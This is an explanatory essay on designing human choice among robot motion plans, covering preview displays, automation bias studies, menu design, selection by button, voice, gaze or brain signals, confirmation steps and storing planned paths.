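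A world model can also produce a predicted video. Yuan and colleagues used one to generate images for a vision-language model to describe, but software could show people such images directly. Video can include effects that a ghost robot usually lacks, such as a glass tipping over when the gripper touches it. Video is probably the most misleading form when it is wrong, because a neural network can produce a sharp, lifelike picture of something that won't happen. Later frames build on earlier ones, so an early mistake carries over to the rest. One video also shows only one of the possible outcomes. If the glass falls over in one run out of five, a person who watches a single prediction has an 80% chance of seeing it stay upright, even if the world model is perfect.

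Tables and charts of time, risk and energy are better for comparing plans than for checking them. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes a simulated route-planning task with such a display. The software coloured each stretch of a route red, yellow or green according to the time or energy it would need, and a bar graph showed how each choice would affect total resource use. Such a display is quick to read, but a single figure hides how much the result could vary. A plan that takes 20 seconds on nine runs out of ten and 70 seconds on the tenth would appear in a table of averages as 25 seconds. A "risk" column also has to specify the harm, since a 2% chance of chipping a glass and a 2% chance of hitting someone's hand should not look the same.

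Showing a plan in two forms helps if the forms can go wrong in different ways. A text label beside a ghost robot drawn over the live camera image covers many of the gaps above. If a text label and an animation both come from the same faulty list of objects, they will agree, which may only make the person more confident in a bad plan.

### Why a preview can be wrong

Every preview combines an estimate of the scene with a prediction of how the robot will move through it. Suppose the screen shows the gripper passing 10 mm above the rim of a glass. The software's estimate of the glass's height has a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 mm, and the arm follows its planned height with a typical error of 3 mm. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 mm. The 10 mm gap is then two standard deviations, so the gripper will touch the glass about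 2% of the time, even though the preview always shows it clearing the rim.

Designers can make this kind of error visible by drawing the gripper with a margin around it for the likely error. With a margin of 10 mm, the ghost gripper would touch the rim on the screen, and the person would know that the plan leaves no clearance beyond that error. A margin of that size does not help if the camera has missed a glass.

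A preview can also go out of date while someone is looking at it. In the remote grasping study by Leeper and colleagues, the screen showed a live camera feed beside a 3D picture of the scene, taken from a single snapshot that the operator could refresh. The snapshot allowed more detail than the wireless link could stream, and objects stayed visible in it when the arm blocked the camera. But many operators found it confusing, and some tried to grasp objects that had already moved. One suggested that the software refresh the picture each time the arm returned to its starting position. That would be an easy improvement, as would showing the snapshot's age.

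### What the robot experiments found

Leeper and colleagues recruited 48 adults who were mostly unfamiliar with robots and randomly assigned each to one of the four grasping methods. Everyone worked through three scenes: a cluttered pile on a table, the same pile surrounded by six fragile-looking vases, and a small, full shelf. They had ten minutes per scene to grasp as many objects as they could. The averages below are adjusted for video game experience, which also clearly affected the results.

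| Method | Objects grasped in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Steer the gripper directly | 3.71 |
| Set waypoints | 3.11 |
| Place the final grasp; the robot plans the route | 6.19 |
| Pick a suggested grasp; the robot plans the route | 6.13 |

People who placed or picked a grasp also caused fewer major collisions than those who steered. A collision counted as major if it moved or knocked over the shelf or a vase, or could have damaged the table or the robot. The motion planner was useful but not reliable, as it caused seven major collisions itself. The four groups did not differ significantly in reported mental effort.

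The improvement over steering seems to have come mainly from the route planning rather than from selection. The groups in the last two rows had the same motion planner, but only the last group had a list of suggested grasps. The list made no measurable difference overall, and on the shelf the people who placed the grasp themselves did better than those who picked from the list. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the list.

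Leeper and colleagues offer several explanations. The software turned an icon green when the arm could reach the grasp without hitting anything on the way. It didn't check whether the object would stay in the gripper or whether the gripper itself would hit an obstacle, but operators often relied on the green icon. One who trusted the planner "executed without fully verifying and the grasp failed". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Other operators adjusted a good suggestion until it became a bad grasp. Some disliked waiting about three seconds for the suggestions to appear.

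A green icon is a poor label for a partial check. A label such as "Arm path clear, grip not checked" is longer, but it makes clear what the operator still has to judge.

The study by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues tested previews with 12 experts. Six had a background in bomb disposal, and the other six had operated a robot for MIT in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition in simulated disaster response. Over two days, each of them controlled a two-armed robot from another room in four ways:

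- They moved a small-scale copy of the arms, which the real arms followed, and watched through cameras.
- They did the same with an added 3D view.
- They placed a virtual hand on the screen, watched an animation of the motion that the software planned, and approved or rejected it.
- They asked the robot for the next motion, watched the animation, and either approved it or took over with the virtual hand.

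The suggestions in the last method came from a model that had learned each task from a human demonstration. The robot offered one motion at a time, so people approved motions rather than choosing from a set. The tasks were to put a cylinder in a container, to hold a box steady while pulling a cylinder out of it, and to open a cabinet and press a button inside. Each person did every task twice with every method, for a total of 288 runs.

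Robot suggestions led to fewer unwanted collisions than any other method, and the experts reported less mental demand and effort with them. Total times with suggestions were similar to those with direct control. Placing the virtual hand was the slowest method, and the bomb-disposal group was slower at it than the competition group. The difference between the groups was not significant with robot suggestions.

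The last two methods both include an animated preview, so the preview can't explain why one of them did so much better. The main difference was who specified where the hands should go. The preview may well have helped in both cases, but the experiment didn't test either method without it. Times and collisions also don't show how well the experts judged what they saw, because they could have got good results by simply approving good suggestions. Extra information doesn't always help. Operators described the 3D view added in the second method as very informative, but it made them slower and didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

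### How people respond to wrong recommendations

To measure judgement, an experiment has to include wrong recommendations. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory set out the possible results in a table. The version here follows Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
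| Recommendation is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Correct acceptances and correct rejections both matter, because someone who accepts every recommendation will accept all the right ones but never reject a wrong one. Chen and colleagues add that a person may rightly reject a recommendation but then choose another wrong option, which is a real danger when there are three plans to choose from.

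Chen and colleagues propose three levels of information that a display can give about an agent, the software that makes the recommendation. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasons and the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain it is. Researchers in the field call this transparency. According to Chen and colleagues, its aim isn't to raise trust as such, since people should trust a system less when they learn that it is unreliable.

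*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the experiment closest to a choice among robot plans. It used a software agent and simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent offered a top recommendation and a secondary one. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. On three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of information it didn't take into account, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Participants had this information, just as a person choosing a robot's plan might know that someone has just mopped the floor.

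Bhaskara describes three levels of display. The lowest gave only a basic plan, without reasons. The middle level added the factors behind the recommendation, such as speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The highest level also showed uncertainty by making parts of the chart and the vehicle icons transparent and adding a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". People accepted correct recommendations roughly 76% of the time at the lowest level, 87% at the middle level and 89% at the highest.

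These rates cover only the five of eight missions on which the agent was right, so the increase from 76% to 89% adds about 8 points to the share of all decisions that are correct. That gain would have disappeared if the same display had also made people less suspicious and lowered correct rejections on the other three missions by 22 points. Mercado and colleagues report that performance rose with transparency, which suggests that this didn't happen. When the display held more information, participants did not take longer to respond and their workload did not increase.

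Showing reasons lets a person see what the agent has left out. If the screen gives "shortest route, glasses undisturbed" as the reason for driving round, someone who knows about the wet floor can see that the planner didn't account for it. The omission would be harder to notice if the screen showed only "drive round".

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that reasons can also do harm. Their participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. In the first experiment, participants had information about the current route only. They were less likely to accept suggestions complacently when they could see the agent's reasons, such as dense fog on the road ahead. But when the display also included the time of the report, complacency returned and performance got worse.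 An hour-old report of fog is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since, and the display gave no guidance. Some participants evidently deferred to the agent when faced with this ambiguity.

In the second experiment, people had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons had little effect on complacent behaviour. Differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the task may offset some of the harm that ambiguous reasons cause. This is a good reason for a robot's menu to show the same facts about every plan. If the screen gives detailed hazards for one route and nothing for the other, people can't compare them and may simply follow the recommendation.

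*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied software that helps airline pilots change a flight plan in the air. Layton and colleagues were concerned with the same brittleness that Cummings describes in route planners. Thirty airline pilots thought aloud as they used the system, and its design strongly influenced how they reasoned and how well they performed. A suggestion can therefore affect a decision before the person accepts or rejects it, by changing which alternatives they explore. A follow-up, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers to find out when computer-generated plans help and when they do harm. Pilots and dispatchers are trained to question a flight plan, so someone who wants a robot to fetch a bottle from a shelf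 is unlikely to be more sceptical than they are.

### When a short list improves decisions

The experiments above mostly concern people who have to catch a machine's mistakes. A short list of options can also protect people from their own mistakes. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people playing an online game about a forest fire, so the evidence comes from software, not robots.

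The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player picks one burning tile to put out, and the fire then spreads at random to neighbouring tiles. An AI agent, trained by trial and error, scores every burning tile. The software fades the low-scoring tiles on the screen, and the player has to pick from the rest.

The rule for making the list is simple. The software rescales the scores so that the best move has 1 and the worst has 0. It keeps the best move and any other move with score *q* that satisfies

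*q* + *W* ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε controls the length of the list and is unrelated to the allowed error in KnowNo. *W* is a small random boost, typically about 0.01. Suppose four moves have scores of 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.30, and ε is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.90, so the first two moves stay on the list and the last one goes. The move at 0.88 needs a boost of at least 0.02 to stay, which happens about 5% of the time. The boost makes players' average results change smoothly as ε changes, so that a search procedure can find a good value of ε without testing every one.

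At ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile. At ε = 0, the list almost always contains only the AI's favourite, so the AI in effect plays alone. The best results came at around ε = 0.1, where players scored about 30% better than players without lists and 2.3% better than the AI alone. The score in this comparison is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so "30% better" means about 30% fewer tiles lost. If an unaided player loses 40 tiles, a player with a well-chosen list would lose about 28.

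The AI was much better at the game than the unaided players, and most of the 30% improvement comes from stopping people making bad moves. People added only 2.3% to what the AI achieved alone. Straitouri and colleagues also picked the best value of ε from the same data they used to measure the improvement, which tends to overstate it slightly. But they found an advantage over the AI at several values of ε, so the effect probably isn't just luck.

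I would not expect the same benefit in a task like the one Mercado and colleagues used, where the person knows something important that the agent doesn't.

It might even reverse, because a strict list would remove the right plan and the person could not bring it back. Players of the fire game had no "none of these" option, but a missing move meant only a few burnt tiles. Straitouri and colleagues say the method needs further work on safety before anyone uses it where the stakes are high. For the arm at the shelf, a short list makes sense as long as the person can reject every plan on it.

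### Designing the menu

The fire game suggests that the number of options should vary. The list should be short when one plan is far better than the rest, but when several are nearly equal, the person should see all of them. A fixed menu of three would include much worse plans in the first case and leave out good ones in the second. Prediction sets vary in size for a similar reason.

Viewing time is also a limit. In the earlier example, the three plans at the shelf take 8, 25 and 40 seconds. Watching all three animations at normal speed takes 73 seconds, longer than the slowest plan takes to carry out. The software can play them faster, but then the person can't judge how fast the arm will move near the glasses. A better solution is to show still pictures of the points where the plans differ, such as the moment the gripper is closest to a rim, and let the person play the full animation if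 they want.

The effects of order and labels are hard to separate. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent called one plan its top recommendation on every mission, so we can't tell from the results how much of the agent's influence came from the label. If people favour whatever comes first, the order of a menu works as a recommendation even without a label. Shuffling the plans removes that advantage on average, but someone who uses the robot every day may then choose the wrong plan by tapping the place where "drive round" was yesterday.

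Whether to mark one plan as recommended depends on what the choice is for. An accurate label helps when the person has to avoid an error. In Mercado and colleagues' task, a person who always followed the label would have been right on five of eight missions (62.5%). Picking between the two plans at random would have been right 50% of the time, if one of them was always right. But a person who always follows the label never catches a wrong recommendation. If all the plans are sound and the robot only needs to know what the person prefers, a label biases the choice towards the planner's objectives for no good reason. Descriptions such as "fastest", "furthest from the glasses" and "stays off the floor" seem better, since they give a reason to choose each plan and let the person weigh those reasons.

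The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, it added only 2 points to the rate of correct acceptance. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate evaluation of an interface for unmanned vehicles, found that performance improved when the display included uncertainty, but perceived usability appeared to fall. A designer who relied on user ratings alone might therefore remove something useful. In another experiment that Bhaskara reviews, reasons and predicted outcomes improved people's awareness of the situation, but not when the display also included uncertainty. The trouble with the hour-old fog report suggests that connecting the uncertainty to a consequence could help. For example, "If this glass is 1 cm taller than it looks, the gripper will hit it" gives the person something to check, whereas "Glass height uncertain" leaves them to work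 out what follows.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasons. They also expected more information to increase workload, but it did not seem to affect workload or response time across the five studies in Bhaskara's review. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show what happens when someone has five seconds to choose. The ten-minute rounds in Leeper and colleagues' study rewarded speed, which may have encouraged operators to trust a green icon without looking further. At the shelf, waiting does no harm, so the menu doesn't need a countdown.

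Repeated prompts are a bigger worry for everyday use. A person who gets as many questions as KnowNo asked when sorting food will soon look for a way to answer them quickly. Suppose a household robot asks 100 questions a week and its first option is fine in 98 of them. Someone who always taps the first option saves a lot of effort but also accepts the two bad plans. The habit is reasonable given their experience, so it is difficult to correct with a warning.

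Laboratory results probably underestimate this problem. An agent that is wrong on three missions out of eight gives people frequent reasons to check, and experiments end before bored participants get into the habit of not checking. Players of the fire game had only ten rounds each, and the top 10% earned double pay, an incentive to pay attention that people using a kitchen robot don't have.

The most direct remedy is to ask fewer questions. Making important questions look different from routine ones also helps, because it gives people a reason to slow down. To find out whether people still check the plans, the manufacturer could occasionally include one with an obvious fault, such as an arm passing through a glass, and count how many people pick it. The software must prevent the robot from carrying out such a plan, and should tell anyone who picks it that it was a test.

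## How does a person make the choice by voice, gaze or button?

After a person settles on a plan, the robot has to identify which one they mean. Its software reads a signal, such as a tap, a spoken word or the direction of the person's gaze, and matches it to one of the displayed options. If either step goes wrong, the robot prepares to carry out a plan the person didn't choose, even if they compared the plans well.

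### Buttons

A button press needs less interpretation than voice or gaze. The software registers where the press landed and looks up which plan was there. Most errors come from a slip of the hand, a tremor or a double tap, but the display can cause them too. If the planner finds a shorter route and the list reorders itself 100 milliseconds before a finger lands, the person can't react in time and selects whichever plan has just moved under their finger. Designers can avoid this by keeping the list fixed until the person answers, or by ignoring taps for about half a second after any change.

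Buttons suit anyone who can reach and press them reliably. A person with only one dependable movement, such as a squeeze of the hand, can use scanning instead. The screen highlights each option in turn, and a single switch picks the highlighted one. With three plans and "none of these" highlighted for two seconds each, the last option comes up after six seconds. A slightly late press picks the next option, so scanning needs a confirmation step more than ordinary buttons do.

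### Speech

A spoken choice passes through two programs: a recogniser, which turns sound into text, and a matcher, which decides which option the text refers to. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot assistant that transcribes speech word by word and treats a phrase as finished after three seconds of silence. During a public demonstration at a noisy convention, the software had trouble separating the user's voice from background noise. It sometimes produced "hallucinated speech", words that the user had not said, and the robot answered them. Filters against unwanted transcription helped at the next event. In the laboratory study that followed, the researchers asked participants to speak loudly, clearly and slowly, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system handles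 mumbled speech in a noisy place.

Phantom words are especially dangerous if the matcher always returns the closest option, because it then treats any noise as a choice. A safer matcher requires a good score and a clear lead over the runner-up. If "over" scores 0.61 and "move" scores 0.57, the robot should ask again. The matcher also has to handle ordinary speech, including negation. "Not the left one" contains "the left one", so a program that only looks for keywords would pick the plan the person has just ruled out.

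Designers can reduce confusion between spoken options by choosing labels that sound different. KnowNo labels its five options A to E, which works on a screen, but the letters are easy to mishear when spoken because B, C, D and E rhyme in English. A language model that writes new options for every scene may also produce two that sound alike. Designers can avoid this by giving each plan a colour from a short list they have already tested for confusion, so that the person only has to say "blue".

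A microphone may pick up speech that isn't meant for the robot, such as "yes, go ahead" said on the telephone or on television. Accepting spoken choices only while a menu is on display avoids most of this. With ten menus a day, each open for 20 seconds, the microphone would be live for 200 seconds out of 16 waking hours, or about 0.3% of the time. However, two people in the kitchen are most likely to discuss the plans while the menu is open, and one may say "I'd go left" to the other. A wake word (a set word that tells the software to start listening) or a button that the person holds while speaking helps to separate commands from conversation.

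Having the robot read the choice back catches many of the remaining errors. The robot says "I'll drive round and come from the left. Is that right?" and waits for an answer. It should treat silence as a no. It should also describe the plan rather than say "option two", which only confirms that the recogniser got the number right. If the software numbers the plans differently from the screen, a person who confirms "option two" would be agreeing to the wrong plan.

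All this takes time, and the delay causes further problems. One participant in the study by Rüppel and colleagues said of the robot, "Maybe it waited a little long to react, or maybe it was my fault". Someone unsure why the robot is slow may repeat the command, and the software may treat the repetition as an answer to the next question. A light that shows when the microphone is live and when the software is working would help. Speech suits people with busy hands or limited movement, provided the recogniser handles their speech well.

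### Why looking is not choosing

Gaze is faster than speech and needs no hands. A typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the eye and films it. Software works out where the eye is pointing from the position of the pupil relative to the light's reflection on the cornea. The eye moves in quick jumps with pauses between them, called fixations, which last roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds. The eye jitters slightly even during a fixation, so the software has to group nearby readings together.

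*The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques* (Jacob, 1991) gave the classic account of what goes wrong when a computer treats a look as a command. People expect to look at things without making anything happen, and their eyes must move around a scene to see it. An interface that responds to every look is pleasant at first, but soon the user "cannot look anywhere without issuing a command". Jacob called this the Midas touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold.

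A common remedy is dwell time, where a look counts only if it stays on an item long enough. Jacob found that 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well when a wrong pick did no harm. On his map of ships, looking at a ship brought up information about it, and looking at another ship replaced that information at once. For menu commands, a 100-millisecond look highlighted an item and a one-second look carried out the command. People needed the full second to read an unfamiliar item, but holding their eyes still that long felt like an unnatural stare. He concluded that gaze was fine for highlighting a command but that a button should execute it. These were observations from his own laboratory, without a formal experiment, but later measurements support them.

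Tien and Atkins (2008), in *Improving Hands-free Menu Selection Using Eyegaze Glances and Fixations*, had surgeons in mind, who may want to change an image on a screen while both hands are busy. Eight volunteers used their eyes to find a named item in a two-level menu, with four dwell times:

| Dwell time | Correct trials | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 370 ms | 98% | 2.97 s |
| 220 ms | 87% | 2.10 s |
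| 177 ms | 81% | 1.96 s |
| 147 ms | 79% | 1.85 s |

Cutting the dwell time from 370 to 220 milliseconds saved less than a second per trial and raised the error rate from 2% to 13%. Everyone started with the longer dwell times, so they had the most practice by the shortest ones, and beginners would probably do worse. Most participants coped by memorising where the items were. One kept his eyes on a neighbouring button and read the labels out of the corner of his eye, because looking straight at them might have selected one.

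A person choosing a robot's plan can't judge the gap between a gripper and a glass out of the corner of their eye. They may need to watch a preview directly for ten seconds or more, far longer than any practical dwell time. A preview should therefore never double as a gaze button, and the button should be well away from anything the person has to study.

A button selected by gaze also needs to be large. The tracker Jacob used was generally accurate to about two degrees, or roughly 2 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Newer trackers are more accurate, but a small calibration error can still move the estimated gaze point onto a neighbouring button.

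### Gaze with a spoken trigger

The software can wait for a separate signal, rather than a long look, and then check where the person is looking. *EyeTAP* (2020) uses voice input as the signal, for people such as medical staff whose hands are both occupied. Hardware for combining gaze and voice is becoming more common. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research in which shipments of smart glasses without displays grew by 210% from 2023 to 2024. These glasses can't show a menu, so a robot would still need a screen or have to read the plans aloud.

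*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a spoken keyword to fix the target for a humanoid robot. The person wears glasses that track their gaze. When they say the keyword, the software identifies the object they are looking at and outlines it in the image from the glasses. It then looks for the most similar object in the image from the robot's camera. If the robot needs to grasp a particular part, such as the handle of a hammer, the software also matches that part within the object. The software follows the target until the person says the keyword again, so they can look elsewhere in the meantime.

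Over 50 trials of each task, the robot went for the intended object in 93.0% of trials and completed the task in 89.0%. For parts of objects, the figures were 80.4% and 72.4%. The best rival method, which located objects from a written description, went for the right object in 68.0% of trials. Gaze was especially helpful with transparent objects. The robot identified the right transparent bottle in 88% of trials, compared with 40% for the best rival. But the rival methods used an unambiguous description of each target, so the objects must have differed in some way that could be described. A row of identical wine glasses would probably be harder for software that matches objects by appearance.

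Changing the target after the robot had started moving worked in 14 of 30 trials, more than the rivals' 4 and 5 but too few to justify letting people change their minds while the arm is moving. A person who wants a different plan should stop the robot first. Zuo and colleagues also acknowledge that gaze can drift or wander to things the person doesn't want. The keyword limits this problem to a single moment, but someone may glance at the robot just as they say the word.

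Gaze2Act lets a person choose an object or a part of one. The learned policy then generates the motion without showing the person alternatives. Gaze2Act's accuracy wouldn't carry over directly to a menu of plans. Matching a person's gaze to a plan should be easier, because each plan has a known position on the screen, but people would also spend much longer looking at plans they don't want.

### What users said about keeping control

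GAMMA, the system described in *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026), goes further in working out what the person wants. The user looks at one or more objects for two seconds each. The software marks these points with numbered dots on the robot's camera image, and a vision-language model infers the task. If the user looks at a plant and then at a tray, the robot should put the plant in the tray. The best model inferred the right intention in 94% of the test scenes that the researchers set up on a table, but in only 73% of scenes from a dataset recorded in more varied surroundings.

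The user picks the objects here, and a model picks nearly everything else. For each object, the software generates nine possible grasps, which are candidate plans at the motion level. The vision-language model chooses one without consulting the user, even though the best arrangement in separate tests chose a suitable grasp only 67% of the time. Showing the user a few of those grasps would have given them a real choice among plans.

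Six students compared GAMMA with a panel of on-screen buttons that moved the arm in one direction at a time, only while they looked at a button. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time and required less effort, yet four of the six preferred the panel. They said it felt more consistent and mentioned "having more direct control". With the panel, they could correct a bad movement as it happened, but a failed grasp with GAMMA usually meant starting again.

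Six healthy students are too few to show what users want, and Tay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without serious mobility impairments often preferred to keep more control. Someone who finds every movement tiring may not share that preference. Designers can still learn from the students' reasons for accepting more work, which they did in return for a way to recover from mistakes. A menu of plans could partly provide this with a "none of these" option and an easy way to stop.

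### Brain signals

Some people can neither speak nor press a switch. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) combines gaze with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The user wears a headset and looks at an object for three seconds, and then the labels "Place" and "Use" appear beside it. The user imagines pushing with the left arm to choose "Place", or pulling with the right to choose "Use". A program trained on 48 practice trials from the same person distinguishes the two patterns of brain activity, and it has to reach the same answer three times in a row to register a choice.

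Eighteen healthy participants used the system to take a drink, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven. The program identified the imagined movement correctly 70% of the time in tests on recorded data, where guessing would give 50%. In live use, the figure rose to 86%. The rule of three helps to explain the rise, because if each answer were independently right 70% of the time, the first run of three matching answers would be right about 89% of the time. But successive answers come from overlapping stretches of the signal, so they tend to be wrong together. The 86% also includes cases in which the user corrected the program. Accuracy varied widely between people, and some could hardly control the signal.

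The participants gave the system a usability score of 76.94 out of 100, which counts as good, and completed nearly every step, but the process was slow. Drinking from the mug and putting it away took 112 seconds on average, of which the arm spent only about 39 carrying out the two actions. Most of the remaining time went on choosing, waiting and resetting.

The correction method is a poor model for a menu of plans. After the program chooses an action, the headset displays the command for five seconds before sending it. If the user looks away during that time, the system sends the opposite command instead of cancelling. With only two actions, this is a clever way to make up for weak signals, but a user who looks away because a child has walked in would still set the arm moving. With three plans, there is no opposite, and looking away should leave the robot still.

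Participants in this experiment chose an object and one of two actions, and a learned policy then determined the robot's movements. None of the participants belonged to the group that would need the system.

### Two-step selection

In two-step selection, one signal highlights a plan and a different signal confirms it, as in Jacob's advice to highlight with the eyes and execute with a button. For example, the person looks at the button for "drive round", the screen outlines that plan, and nothing happens until they press a switch or say "confirm".

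Suppose the software misreads 5% of first signals and highlights the wrong plan. If people confirm 2% of those wrong highlights, the share of picks that end up wrong is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1%. That is one wrong pick in a thousand, compared with fifty in a thousand if the first signal were enough. In the other 4.9% of cases, the person notices the wrong highlight and tries again. The 5% is not far-fetched, given that Gaze2Act went for the wrong object in 7% of trials.

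The 2% must be the rate at which people confirm wrong highlights. Counting only how often the switch misfires would miss people who press it out of habit. If people confirm 60% of wrong highlights out of habit, then 3% of picks are wrong, and the extra step helps very little.

Multiplying the error rates also fails if both signals tend to go wrong at the same times. Suppose separate tests show average error rates of 5% for a spoken choice and 2% for a spoken confirmation, but all the errors occur in the noisiest tenth of conversations. In that tenth, the software misreads half of the choices and a fifth of the confirmations. Both can then go wrong together in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of all cases, ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the averages. Confirming with a button instead of speech removes noise as a shared cause of error.

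*MindEye-OmniAssist* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a version that adds a spoken confirmation. The robot infers a task from the objects that the user looks at and asks aloud whether it is right. The user looks down to agree or up to refuse, and looking at the middle of the view has no effect. In 55 trials with five people, the system recognised the intention in 52 and completed the task in 41. Even a correctly confirmed choice can therefore fail, and the causes here included the arm not avoiding obstacles. The neutral middle area is a sensible way to reduce the Midas touch problem, in which ordinary looking is mistaken for a command. However, selection and confirmation both depend on the same eye tracker, and if its estimates drift downwards, the software could register ordinary looking as agreement.

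Selecting in two steps with the eyes alone can still work well under good conditions. In a pilot for their dwell-time experiment, Tien and Atkins had 12 people look at an item for about 700 milliseconds and then glance at a separate "Select" box. The participants made no wrong selections and took about two seconds per pick.

Asking a person to confirm their choice protects against misread signals but not against bad judgement, because someone who has decided on a plan that will hit the glass will confirm that plan too.

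### Choosing the channels

| Channel | Speed | Accidental activation | Hands-free | As the confirming step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button or switch | Fast if within reach | Low | No, unless the head or another part of the body can work it | Best choice |
| Gaze with dwell time | Fast | High with short dwell times | Yes | Weak, especially after a gaze highlight |
| Gaze with a trigger | Fast, plus the time for the trigger | Moderate; depends on the trigger | Yes, with a spoken trigger | Usable if the trigger is reliable |
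| Speech | Several seconds with read-back | Moderate; high in noise | Yes | Good after gaze in a quiet room |
| Brain signals | Slow | High without further checks | Yes | Last resort |

These ratings are rough, because no experiment here compared all the channels on the same menu. For most people at the shelf, tapping a plan and then pressing a separate "go" button would be enough. A person who can't use their hands could highlight a plan with their eyes and confirm it by voice. Designers should let people switch channels, since someone's voice may tire over a day and an eye tracker may work badly in bright sunlight.

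A command to stop must not depend on the channel a person uses to choose. A frightened person may turn their head, and an eye tracker can then lose sight of their eyes. A speech system that waits for three seconds of silence before it processes "stop" is too slow, because a gripper moving at 60 mm per second, the speed of the arm under GAMMA's gaze panel, would travel 18 cm in that time. The person, or a carer, therefore needs a separate stop device that they can operate without the menu, the microphone or the eye tracker. Software can also accept a spoken "stop" with no wake word or confirming step, because stopping a robot arm by mistake usually wastes only a little time.

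## What should be stored for each plan while the person decides?

A person may take a few seconds or several minutes to choose. If the software stores the whole branch for each plan, meaning the candidate plan and the computation that produced it and could continue it, the robot can run the plan the person saw. It can also start sooner than if the software had stored only the button labels and had to recompute the chosen plan. Stored branches let the software offer another plan if the chosen one fails, and let people reconstruct the decision later.

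### The plan on the screen and the plan that runs

At the shelf, the menu lists "reach over the glasses" as plan B. In the preview, the robot's elbow stays in front of the shelf while the gripper passes 1 cm above the rims. The person watches the preview, finds nothing wrong and taps B. The software has already discarded the previewed path, so it runs the planner again for plan B.

Many planners for robot arms search at random. RRT-Connect, a common one, grows two trees of collision-free arm postures, one from the arm's present posture and one from the target. It keeps picking random postures and extending the trees towards them until the trees meet. A second run with different random numbers grows different trees and can return a different path. That path may reach the same bottle over the same glasses and carry the same label, but swing the elbow across the end of the shelf, where there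 is a jug that the depth camera missed. The person could have noticed the elbow heading for the jug only in a preview of the second path.

If one in ten of the planner's paths hits the jug and the person rejects every path they see hit it, a robot that runs the stored path never hits the jug. But a robot that plans again after the person chooses still hits it one time in ten, as often as if nobody had watched the preview.

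Asking a language model again is no safer. KnowNo shuffles its options, so B could stand for a different step after a second prompt. The order of the options can also change the model's answer. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a small language model chose skills and objects for a simulated robot arm. When it was given the same candidates in seven different orders, its choice changed with the order in 46 of 120 saved situations.

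Rerunning the planner with a stored seed, the number that starts its random-number generator, reliably reproduces a plan only if everything else stays identical, including the software version, the scene, the time limit and the order in which parallel calculations finish. The order matters because rounding can change a sum. Many neural networks use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which whole numbers just above 256 come in steps of two. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. A graphics processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can therefore get a slightly different probability, which is sometimes enough to change a random choice between two words or two movements.

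In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that no seed fixed the order in which one step of the analysis put groups of equal size. In 12 of 31 random orders, the study's main test would have given a more favourable verdict. Because a seed may not control every source of variation, it is safer to save the arm's path itself and keep the seed for engineers who later want to know how the planner found it.

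### Starting, falling back and looking back

If a plan's path is stored, the robot can start moving as soon as the final checks pass. The time saved depends on the planner. In *AgenticCache*, Kim, Wu and Tambe (2026) measured simulated agents that call a language model at every step and found that these calls took up over 70% of the running time. A long wait after the person chooses is annoying, and it also gives people and objects time to move before the robot does.

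Keeping the other plans is useful if the chosen one fails a check. For example, if the person picks "drive round" and a child then leaves a toy in the way, the software can offer the other two plans again at once. It shouldn't start either by itself, since the person hasn't said which of them would be acceptable. If the robot often needs a second choice, the software could prompt for one in advance.

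Stored alternatives become much less useful once the robot moves, because every trajectory starts from a particular arm posture and floor position. A robot halfway round the shelf is no longer at the start of "reach over the glasses". To switch to that plan, it has to go back or plan a connecting motion, and the person hasn't previewed either.

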